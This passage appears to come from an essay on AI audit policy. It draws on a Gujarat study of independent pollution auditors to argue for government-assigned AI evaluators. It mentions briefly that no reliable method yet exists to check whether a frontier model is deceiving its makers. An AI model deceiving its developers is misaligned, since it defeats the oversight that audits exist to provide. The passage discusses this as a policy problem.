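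The auditors in both groups came from the same profession, so the difference lay in who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Governments could arrange AI audits in a similar way, instead of letting companies choose their own evaluators as they do now. Two conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce. There were enough qualified auditors to assign at random, and a second person could measure the same chimney again and get a reliable answer. A second team can recount the patients a sepsis alarm missed, but there is not yet an equally reliable way to check a claim that a frontier model is not deceiving its makers.
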